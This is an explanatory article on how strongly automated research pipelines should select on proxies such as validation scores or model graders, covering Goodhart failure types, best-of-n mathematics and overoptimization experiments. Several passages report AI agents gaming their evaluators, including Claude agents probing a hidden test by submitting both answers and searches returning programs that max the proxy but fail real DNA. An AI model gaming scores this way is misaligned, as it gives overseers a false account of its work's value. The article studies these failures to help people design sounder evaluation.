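# Limiting selection pressure on proxies of research value

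## What is selection pressure on a proxy of research value?

Automated research systems are programs, usually built around large language models, that propose research ideas, write code to test them, run the experiments and use the results to decide what to do next. They produce far more ideas than anyone can pursue, so most must be filtered out using a proxy for research value that a computer can measure, such as a test score or a grade from another model. Selection pressure is how strongly that measurement determines which ideas are kept. The stronger the pressure, the more the final choice depends on the quality of the measurement, and past some point a system may do better with less pressure.

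A pipeline might generate 1,000 ideas for making a language model more accurate, score each one and use its whole budget on the top scorer. Each idea is a *candidate*, as an experiment, a program or a finished paper would be in other pipelines. The score is a *research-value proxy*, a measurable number used in place of the candidate's *true value*, which is what the research is worth. Nobody can observe true value when choosing a candidate, so experimenters use the closest measurement available, a *held-out evaluation* that played no part in generating or selecting the candidates. Keeping the top scorer out of n candidates is called *best-of-n*. The proxy has no effect on the choice when n = 1, but in this pipeline, where n = 1,000, 999 candidates are rejected based on the proxy alone.

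Real pipelines look much like this. The one in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) generated 4,000 seed ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing. Removing duplicates left only about 5% of them, or roughly 200 per topic. A language model then ranked these in a five-round tournament of pairwise comparisons. The evidence that it could do this was a test on old conference submissions, in which it picked the accepted paper over a rejected one 71.4% of the time.

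In a later held-out evaluation by the same Stanford group, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the machine's ideas and 19 human ones, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the results blind. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the machine's ideas fell from 6.00 before execution to 4.13 after it, while the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. One would expect such a drop from ideas selected using a flawed score, but language models may also write proposals that read better than they work. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the human ideas came one per author and had not been selected in this way.

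People select hard among research ideas because good ones are rare. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes trying about ten ideas to get one that worked, and cites another system, DeepScientist, whose roughly 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine advances. At DeepScientist's rate, a pool of 1,000 ideas contains about four good ones. If a proxy passes all four and wrongly passes only 5% of the rest, about fifty bad ideas pass too. The rarity of good ideas is therefore a reason to search widely, but it also makes the proxy's wrong passes outnumber its correct ones.

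### What the proxies leave out

The most direct proxy is a validation metric, the performance of a program on data kept apart from its training. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) runs hundreds of model-generated ideas in parallel and uses the results to guide an evolutionary search. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google Cloud, searches for the highest score reachable within a budget and returns the best-scoring solution. Such a metric measures how well one program did on one task. It does not measure whether the gain carries over to other data, whether the program works for the reason its author gives, or whether the task was worth solving. AIM partly addresses these gaps with an auditing step. The audit discards results that are trivial, off-task or obtained by exploiting the scorer, and rewrites the stated idea when the code does something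 else, but it does not assess whether the task was worth solving.

Language-model reviewers take fewer resources because they can grade an idea before anyone runs it, but this also means their grades don't measure whether it works. Their absolute grades are poor enough that *SciDER* (2026) avoids them and only asks the model to rank ideas against each other on novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity. Ranking doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the first author chose 49 ideas by hand from the pipeline's output, and only 17 of them were among the model's own picks.

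Predicted citations are a step further removed from the work itself. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained a judge model to pick which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, and the 30-billion-parameter version was right on 82.7% of test pairs. The judge was then used to train a second model that proposes research ideas. It compares each proposal with every other in a group, and the proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This training is also a form of selection pressure, because it makes high-scoring proposals more common before any ranking takes place. The judge reads only titles and abstracts, so it cannot tell a sound result from an unsound one with the same abstract. Citations also depend on fashion and the size of a field, not just merit, although matching papers by field and date removes some of that effect.

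Signs of rigour, such as reproducible code or analysis plans registered in advance, are also imperfect proxies for research value. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) examines 23 recent papers that propose machine-readable signals of rigour, and objects to a shift in them from *integrity filtering* to *epistemic filtering*. Integrity filtering checks for plagiarism, fake citations or numbers that a paper's own code cannot reproduce, and Hullman accepts it. Epistemic filtering ranks or rejects work on signals thought to go with good science, which she argues are much weaker than their reputation suggests. Her best example is replication. A false result can replicate very reliably if every replication shares the same flaw, such as test data that leaked into training, and a real improvement can fail to replicate on a benchmark too small to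 show it.

A signal's value also depends on the question. In a model fitted to a body of psychology studies, Hullman found that neither statistical significance nor a successful replication improved decisions about whether an effect's reported direction was right, but both improved decisions about how strong the effect was relative to noise. She concludes that any reviewer relying on such proxies can be gamed, and that builders should state which property a signal bears on, under what assumptions, and for which decision. She argues mostly by cases, so her argument shows that these signals can mislead but not how often they do.

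### When the check of correctness is perfect

Mathematics looks like the exception. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a pipeline that counts solved problems appears to have a score without error.

On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, disputed that this is the right thing to count. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would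 then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. When solutions are announced in a rush, with no time to isolate the new method, the number of solved problems can rise without mathematicians gaining or developing new insight.

Thousands of people signed the medallists' statement. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but rejected the conclusions the medallists drew from that. He argued that computer-assisted proofs, and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, had already changed what counts as understanding, or even as a proof. A community may need to work through what an AI system produces, as it already does with human work. The dispute is partly about what true value is, and better proof checking cannot resolve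 that. But both sides agree that a proof can be correct without being understood, so the count of solved problems is a proxy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds. In its basic model of selection, a decision-maker who cannot see the goal G keeps only the cases in which a metric M exceeds a threshold c, and raising c increases the selection pressure.

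*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Let the metric be the goal plus a random error,

$$M = G + \text{error}.$$

Selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky errors. For example, a training method may top a results table because its random seed was favourable. Suppose that true value and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. The top scorer among 1,000 ideas will then score about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above the average idea, and half of that, 2.3, will be luck. It is worth far less than its score but still much more than a typical idea, and it remains the best bet as long as the error has this form.

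In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, and data from ordinary candidates do little to predict the change. Among programs that gain a point or two on a benchmark, the better score usually belongs to the better method. A program that jumps from 70% to 99% more likely had access to the test answers. A candidate with a very high proxy score and little or negative true value is an *exploit*, whether or not anyone intended it. A search is in *overoptimization* when true value falls as the score rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart much as extrapolation differs from interpolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search scales up.

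*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric without advancing the goal. Careful researchers tend to run many ablations, experiments that remove one component of a method at a time, and reviewers reward papers that contain them. A pipeline that adds ablation tables to a weak paper gets the same reward without doing careful research. The medallists' complaint is similar, because solutions indicated insight while insight was the only known way to reach them.

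Sources differ on what counts as causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, and class a mistaken causal assumption during pure selection as regressional or extremal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also applies it to selection. In the paper's example, a scoring model has learned that long answers tend to be good, and selection then picks answers that are long but not good. The stricter usage is useful for research pipelines because it distinguishes best-of-n over a fixed pool, which only selects, from a search that keeps rewriting its best candidate to raise the score, which also intervenes.

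*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, including goals the decision-maker created by offering a reward. Gao et al. (2022) excluded it from their results because their models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models. Models have since become capable of these strategies. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists tricks used by nine Claude agents searching for ways to train a strong model from a weaker one's labels. Some submitted both possible answers to a hidden test question and compared the scores to find the correct one.

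### The gap, and two kinds of taste

Akhbari's paper is a scheme for describing research systems, with no new experiments, and its most useful move for this subject is to treat the evaluator as part of the system. Leaving aside the weights that fold several criteria into one number, he defines the *proxy-quality gap* of a run as

$$\Delta = |e - q|,$$

where e is the evaluator's score and q the true quality of what the run returned. Akhbari concedes that q is uncomputable in general, so the gap is something to estimate with held-out evaluations. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, which matters a good deal here. An evaluator that underrates half the candidates and overrates the other half has the same average gap as one that underrates them all, but best-of-n will hand over the overrated ones. Akhbari calls this cost of selecting on a miscalibrated score the *overfitting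 tax*, and it rises with the number of runs the search ranks.

The scheme also separates two meanings of the common complaint that automated researchers lack taste. *Generative taste* is the rate at which a system proposes novel work before any score comes in. *Evaluative taste* is the size of the gap between the score and the research's actual value. A system that proposes too little novel work needs another model, more varied starting points or more randomness, while a gamed score needs a better-protected evaluator. One kind of taste can improve without the other. Giving each of the Claude agents its own research direction made their proposals more varied but left the evaluator as easy to trick as before.

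Akhbari overstates the problem when he claims that, with a miscalibrated evaluator, searching harder produces high-scoring but poor work however good the proposals were. If the evaluator has only regressional error, the winner is overrated but still well above average, and a better generator raises the true value of the selected work. His advice to fix the evaluator before attributing gains to the generator is sounder, because a rising score alone cannot show which of them caused the rise.

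A developer who cannot soon fix the evaluator can weaken the selection instead. There are four main ways to do this. The simplest is to compare fewer candidates. If one idea in 1,000 is an exploit, a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 20 has a 2% chance. A search that improves its candidates step by step can stop earlier, while the score is still rising. A pipeline can also choose at random among the good candidates. If one of the top 100 is an exploit, it then has a 1% chance of being chosen, whereas best-of-n would pick it every time. Some research funders similarly use partial lotteries, in which reviewers screen the proposals and the funder chooses at random among those that pass or are too close to rank. Finally, a search can select for variety by keeping the best candidate of each kind, so that an exploit takes only one place in the archive.

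Each of these gives up some true value when the error is only regressional, because the top scorer is then the right choice. The calculations also assume that exploits are rare. An agent that has learned to produce them at will can fill a pool of 20 as easily as a pool of 1,000, and a random draw from its highest-scoring work will usually pick an exploit. It also matters what counts towards the 20, since an agent that privately tries fifty versions and submits one has already done most of the selecting.

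## How does true value change as selection gets harder?

The simplest case is regressional Goodhart, noise without exploits. The score M is true value V plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Measure V from the average candidate, so that an average idea is worth 0. A candidate with score m is then worth, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m,$$

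where σ_V is the standard deviation of true value and σ_e that of the error. If the two are equal, a candidate is worth on average half its score.

Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the same fraction applies to the winner. Write E_n for the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's true value then averages

$$\rho\,\sigma_V E_n, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

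where ρ is the correlation between score and true value, 0.71 when the spreads are equal. In that case the winner is worth 1.09 standard deviations for n = 10, 1.77 for n = 100, 2.29 for n = 1,000 and 2.72 for n = 10,000. It always disappoints, but more selection never hurts, because E_n never stops growing. It does grow slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), so each tenfold increase in candidates buys less than the one before. A better proxy can be worth far more than a bigger pool. If the error has three times the spread of true value, the best of 1,000 is worth about 1.0, slightly less than the best of 10 under the original proxy.

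Selection can still be working when score and true value are only weakly correlated among the finalists. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if true value and the score's error are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value approaches zero as the selection threshold rises, while the average true value of those selected keeps increasing. If true value and error have equal spreads, the correlation falls from 0.71 in the whole pool to about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand, but the top scorer still has the highest expected true value.

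Large errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. This proxy still ranks candidates perfectly, so best-of-n still picks the best one.

### Why exploits produce a peak

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every ordinary candidate but is worth −1, one standard deviation less than the average idea. With probability 0.999ⁿ, the pool contains no exploit and the winner is worth the same as before; otherwise, an exploit wins.

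| Candidates (n) | Winner's true value, no exploits | Chance of an exploit in the pool | Expected true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

Expected true value peaks at about n = 90 candidates. Every extra candidate carries the same one-in-1,000 risk of being an exploit, but the benefit of an extra ordinary candidate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the risk eventually outweighs it. Going from 100 candidates to 200 raises the expected true value of the top-scoring ordinary candidate from 1.77 to 1.94, but it also raises the chance of an exploit from 9.5% to 18%. Because an exploit's true value is nearly three standard deviations lower, overall expected true value drops from 1.51 to 1.41, even though the winner's score keeps rising.

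Where the peak falls depends most on how rare exploits are. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, the peak comes at about n = 650, where the winner is worth 2.0. It also depends on how harmful exploits are. Exploits worth −10 bring the peak down to about n = 27, and even worthless exploits produce a peak, at about n = 130. Accuracy on ordinary candidates has little effect on where the peak falls. Removing all the noise but leaving the exploits raises the winner's value at the peak from 1.51 to 2.17, but moves the peak only from about n = 90 to about n = 100. Making a proxy more accurate on typical ideas therefore gives a developer a better winner but very little room to search harder.

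Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a general condition for the peak. Replace each score by its percentile u in the generator's output, running from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true value at that percentile. The winner's percentile has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so true value stops rising at the n for which

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

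The factor 1 + n ln u changes sign at a percentile very close to 1 − 1/n. Raising n slightly therefore shifts probability from candidates below the top 1/n of scores to those within it. This increases expected true value only while the candidates within the top 1/n are worth more than those below. At n = 1,000, whether raising n further helps depends on the candidates in the top 0.1% of scores, and a held-out evaluation of typical candidates provides almost no information about them.

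Khalaf and colleagues also list four shapes that the curve can take: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. These are the only possible shapes if true value itself turns at most once along the score range, but their theorem covers every bounded true value, which is too broad. For example, if r(u) = 4u − 5u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰, the winner is worth 1.89 at n = 4, 0.81 at n = 30 and 1.77 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem can also fail if, say, mild tricks cluster around the 97th percentile of scores and real advances score higher. A fall in true value therefore probably means that a pipeline has selected too hard, but this isn't certain.

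Their experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that equaled the true value except among the top scorers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. True value under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, even though the proxy was perfect over most of its range.

### Light and heavy tails

Exploits are an extreme kind of error. Between them and normal noise lie errors that are usually small and occasionally enormous, and for these the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

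$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why the tails of the distributions matter. Large values of a normal variable become rare so fast that a draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of reaching 5. If true value and error are both normal, a very high score therefore most likely comes from a fairly good candidate with a fairly lucky error. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from one very large term than from two fairly large ones, and if the error has the heavier tail, the very large term is nearly always the error.

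Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into theorems. They model selection as keeping the candidates that score above a threshold. A quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction of outputs, selects in the same way. Suppose error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stricter sense than usual, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average eventually returns to what it would be without selection. In the post's worked example, it rises under mild selection before it falls.

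This return to the average is the "catastrophe" of the title. A reader of the post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that the word echoes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses a skill completely, and that selection can't do worse than the average when errors are independent. In the one-in-1,000 example, if the rare candidates had a huge random error but were otherwise ordinary, the winner at n = 1,000 would be worth 0.84 instead of 0.21, and a larger n would take its value towards 0, not −1. A research pipeline that had paid for thousands of candidates would still get nothing for its money.

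The theorems also provide the best argument for hard selection in research. If true value has an even heavier tail than the error, the highest scores come almost entirely from real merit. That may describe fields where a few discoveries are worth more than all the rest combined. But the proxy must then be able to reflect how much better those discoveries are, which a reviewer's grade capped at 10 can't do.

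These results assume that error is independent of true value, which is hard to defend. A reviewer of the post pointed out that an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Such an error doesn't behave like random noise. Even a dependence that looks harmless can undo the good result, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. True value is standard normal, candidates within one standard deviation of the average get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value and exact for the best candidates. But only about one candidate in 32,000 has a true value high enough to score 4 without error, while about one in 55 is a mediocre candidate whose error raises its score to 4. As selection gets harder, the winner's true value gets closer to zero.

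Selection can do more harm when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that power-law errors, a common heavy-tailed kind, can make a measure negatively correlated with its goal. The paper constructs a case in which the least valuable candidates get the largest errors, so harder selection drives true value to its minimum. In this case true value falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. A developer judging a proxy therefore has to know which kinds of candidates get the large errors, as well as how large the errors are.

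Kwa and colleagues studied the tails of scores from two *reward models*, networks that score text by how much people would like it. One model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 answers from a chat model but were harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The other model's scores looked roughly normal on the random strings. An automated search for strings with very high scores found only modest scores. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed, although they could not search every possible string. Research scores may differ, because a program's measured speed-up, for instance, has no fixed ceiling, and a bug that skips the computation can produce an enormous one.

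Light-tailed errors give only limited protection. Test accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its errors have no heavy tail, but a program that has read the answers will still beat every program that hasn't. The peak in the one-in-1,000 example requires only that the highest scores be linked to low value.

### The experiments of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first work to measure the whole curve carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and defined true value as its score. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then used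 the proxies to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

To put different amounts of selection on one scale, they used *KL divergence*, a measure in units called nats of how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would produce unselected. For best-of-n it follows from the density n uⁿ⁻¹ of the winner's percentile. Without selection the density is 1 everywhere, so

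$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many candidates, so brute-force sampling is an inefficient way to select very hard.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score, measured from its unselected average, the best-of-n results fitted

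$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator step by step so that its answers score higher. There the fit was

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The second formula cannot be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton say so.

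The best-of-n formula fits the two examples above fairly well. Under normal noise, true value grows roughly as √(ln n), and so in proportion to d, which is the α term. The same paper shows that if such noise were the only fault, the gold score would have to rise whenever the proxy score did. It did not, so something else must account for the β term. The paper attributes it mainly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failure on answers unlike those it learned from. But with real proxies, true value fell more slowly after its peak than in the one-in-1,000 example. Under the fitted law, true value returns to its unselected level at four times the KL divergence of the peak, so a curve that peaks at n = 90 would return to that level at around n = 3 million, compared with about n = 1,200 in the example.

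The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it was chosen using results only up to n = 1,000, and new results up to n = 60,000 then followed the curve. This is a real test of the curve's shape, though in a single setting.

As the proxy model grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and the falling β made the gold score decline more gently. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score, but the pattern was less simple. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a good deal, while training on the same ones four times didn't help.

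A generator with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly good news for research pipelines, since it suggests that using a stronger model need not make a given score riskier to select on. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately trick its evaluator.

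Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, to discourage the model from drifting too far. In these experiments the penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. The penalty worked like early stopping, in that a developer could have reached the same true value by training without it and stopping sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

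### What later work confirmed and revised

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is an upper bound rather than an exact value. It is close to the true KL divergence only if the generator rarely repeats an output. For a generator with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit.

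Research generators produce many duplicates. In the Stanford pipeline described earlier, only about 200 of 4,000 ideas on each topic remained after deduplication. The formula gives 7.3 nats for n = 4,000. If the generator could produce only those 200 ideas, all equally likely, the true selection pressure could not exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats, and counting raw candidates would overstate it considerably.

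True value also rose and then fell in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models of three sizes directly on human preferences between summaries, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true value. The pattern appeared with all three methods. The runs with the loosest limits on drift did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, and the smallest model was affected most. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is much better established than either formula.

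*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest repetition of the original design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and pools of up to 8,192 answers. It found that the highest achievable true value grows very slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

All of these studies let one model judge another. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used school mathematics problems with known answers instead, selecting solutions with a reward model. Accuracy rose with n and then fell, so the peak is not a quirk of using a model as the truth. They also proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

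$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε² is the proxy's average squared error on the generator's ordinary output, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the good answers. The first term falls as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because more draws mean more chances to meet a large error, even one too rare to show up in the average. Balancing the two gives a best n proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε allows about 1.6 times as many candidates. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a proxy with harmless errors can go much further. But it does support comparing more candidates when good ones are rare, and fewer when the proxy is poor.

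In recent experiments, true value kept rising for longer when the proxy was better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained to answer medical questions with a weaker grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and a stronger one, which agreed on 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving when training ended, although it also earned some credit that the panel rejected.

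*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause, because an exact checker could grade the model's reasons as well as its decisions. Training on the exact grade raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a checker that was too generous in one respect raised the generous score to 0.940 but lowered the exact grade to 0.667, and a second kind of generosity also left the exact grade below its starting point. One of the other flaws the experimenters introduced did no harm, as the theory predicts, since an error matters only if it rewards something that selection can find more of.

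Harder selection can reduce true value even when the pool of candidates is small by the standards of automated research. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (2026), a robot controller proposed several movements and an imperfect predictor chose among them. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 50, the predictor's score for the chosen movement increased, but the movement's score in an accurate simulator fell.

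### Does this carry over to research?

The shape of the curve probably carries over from chat answers to research, because a peak requires only a proxy whose highest scores go to worse candidates than its nearly highest ones. The specific numbers almost certainly don't carry over. The 2022 gold model was a neural network of the same family as its proxies, so they may have shared blind spots that real users would have noticed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also point out that their design leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. In research, that gap may be larger than the one between the proxy and the gold model.

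Chat answers also take little compute to generate, and they are short and independent of one another. A generator can write 60,000 of them, and the law describes the average over many prompts. A research pipeline might run a few hundred experiments and choose once. Its developers would have trouble telling whether it had passed the peak, because one disappointing winner could be ordinary noise. Many pipelines also rewrite their best candidates instead of drawing new ones, so the KL formula for best-of-n does not apply to them.

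KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare how hard different methods select. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a change of style that affects no score still adds to it. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true value began to fall, and cautioned that "not all nats are equal". A developer can't use that figure as a limit for an evolutionary search over programs. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when true value was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. That comparison works only between methods that use the same proxy.

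The assumption most likely to fail in research is that exploits stay equally rare. If the generator in the one-in-1,000 example learned to produce an exploit one time in ten, the best pool size would be three candidates. The winner would then be worth only 0.17 standard deviations more than an average honest idea, so limiting selection would preserve very little gain.

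## Do automated research systems lose true value when they chase a score?

Automated research systems sometimes lose true value when they chase a score, but in most experiments so far true value has levelled off instead of falling. The clearest losses come from agents that kept optimizing one narrow score until they found programs that satisfied it without doing the task well. When the score combined several tests and the agents never saw the test questions, gains carried over to held-out evaluations.

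### One-shot programs and long runs on the same task

The closest test of best-of-n on research output is in *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026). Smith, an independent researcher, had a language model write programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy was a program's score on 15 synthetic test cases. The held-out evaluation used real DNA for 53 proteins and measured how well a program's motifs separated sequences that a protein binds from random stretches of the genome, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

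Smith first collected two pools of one-shot programs, which the model wrote without any feedback on their scores. The first pool had 114 programs from a long prompt that walked the model through the scientific method, and the second had 88 from a simpler prompt. For most programs, a higher proxy score went with a higher held-out score, but this relationship broke down at about 0.87, the highest proxy score any one-shot program reached. The top scorer in the first pool performed pathologically on real DNA. Smith then simulated best-of-n on random samples from each pool. As n grew, the winner's held-out score fell in the first pool but rose and levelled off in the second.

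The fall in the first pool depends on that single program, so this case is like the earlier one-in-1,000 example, but with a rate of one in 114. A sample of 15 contains the program about one time in eight. The difference between the pools is also weak evidence about the prompts. Even if the simpler prompt produced such programs at the same rate, there would be a 48% chance of finding none among the 83 programs from its pool that Smith scored on real DNA.

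The proxy also missed good work. The one-shot program that did best on real DNA scored 0.876 there, but its proxy score was 0.802, only half a standard deviation above its pool's average. The highest proxy score among 15 programs from that pool averaged 0.846, so best-of-n would rarely have chosen this program.

Smith also tested ten versions of an agent that revised its program for at least 15 rounds, using the program's proxy score as feedback. Seven of them did not clearly beat the best of 15 one-shot programs, even on the proxy. The version with the shortest prompt did clearly beat it, and its best run reached a proxy score of 0.999, compared with 0.869 for the best one-shot program. This lead vanished on real DNA, where that version's best program scored 0.874.

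One run did much worse. An early program scored 0.816 on real DNA, one from the middle scored 0.844, and a late one scored 0.699, while the proxy score climbed to 1.019. (Unlike the held-out score on real DNA, the proxy score could exceed 1.) Smith describes this as the steepest fall within any run, so it shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

Three open-source evolutionary frameworks, which repeatedly alter the programs that score best, showed a similar pattern. One of them, OpenEvolve, reached a held-out score of 0.850 after only ten evaluations and peaked at 0.862 after about 1,000. Programs from the middle of the runs generally scored around 0.85 or 0.86. But programs from the final phase, when the proxy score had reached about 1.0, either scored between 0.58 and 0.60, little better than chance, or found no motifs at all in real DNA. A developer who ran the full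 search and returned the program with the highest proxy score would have ended up with one of these.

The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from an evolutionary run whose proxy score peaked at only 0.836. Two repeat runs with the same settings reached higher proxy scores but did worse on real DNA, at 0.805 and 0.702. This pattern is consistent with the first run doing well because its search stayed mild. However, Smith scored several hundred programs on the held-out benchmark, so the highest score there is also partly due to luck, and three runs are too few to separate the two explanations.

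All of this evidence comes from one author, one language model and one task, and the proxy had 15 synthetic cases. A test so small and artificial is probably easier to overfit than most research scores.

### More hours on machine-learning competitions

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied a broader set of tasks: 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from contests on the website Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its final program scores above the competition's threshold on test data that the agent can't see. The agent uses a validation score to guide its search and submits the program with the highest validation score.

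The researchers compared the medal rate implied by the validation scores of an existing agent, AIDE, with the rate it actually earned. The implied rate rose throughout the 24-hour runs, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

A misleading score could have caused this by sending the search in the wrong direction or by picking the wrong program at the end. To separate these effects, Toledo and colleagues left the searches unchanged but chose the final program by its test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points across four agents. For two of the agents, using test scores during the search as well brought no further benefit. For the other two, which always tried to improve their current top-scoring program, changing only the final choice closed more than 60% of the gap to using test scores throughout. Most of the loss therefore came from agents submitting a worse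 program than one they had already found.

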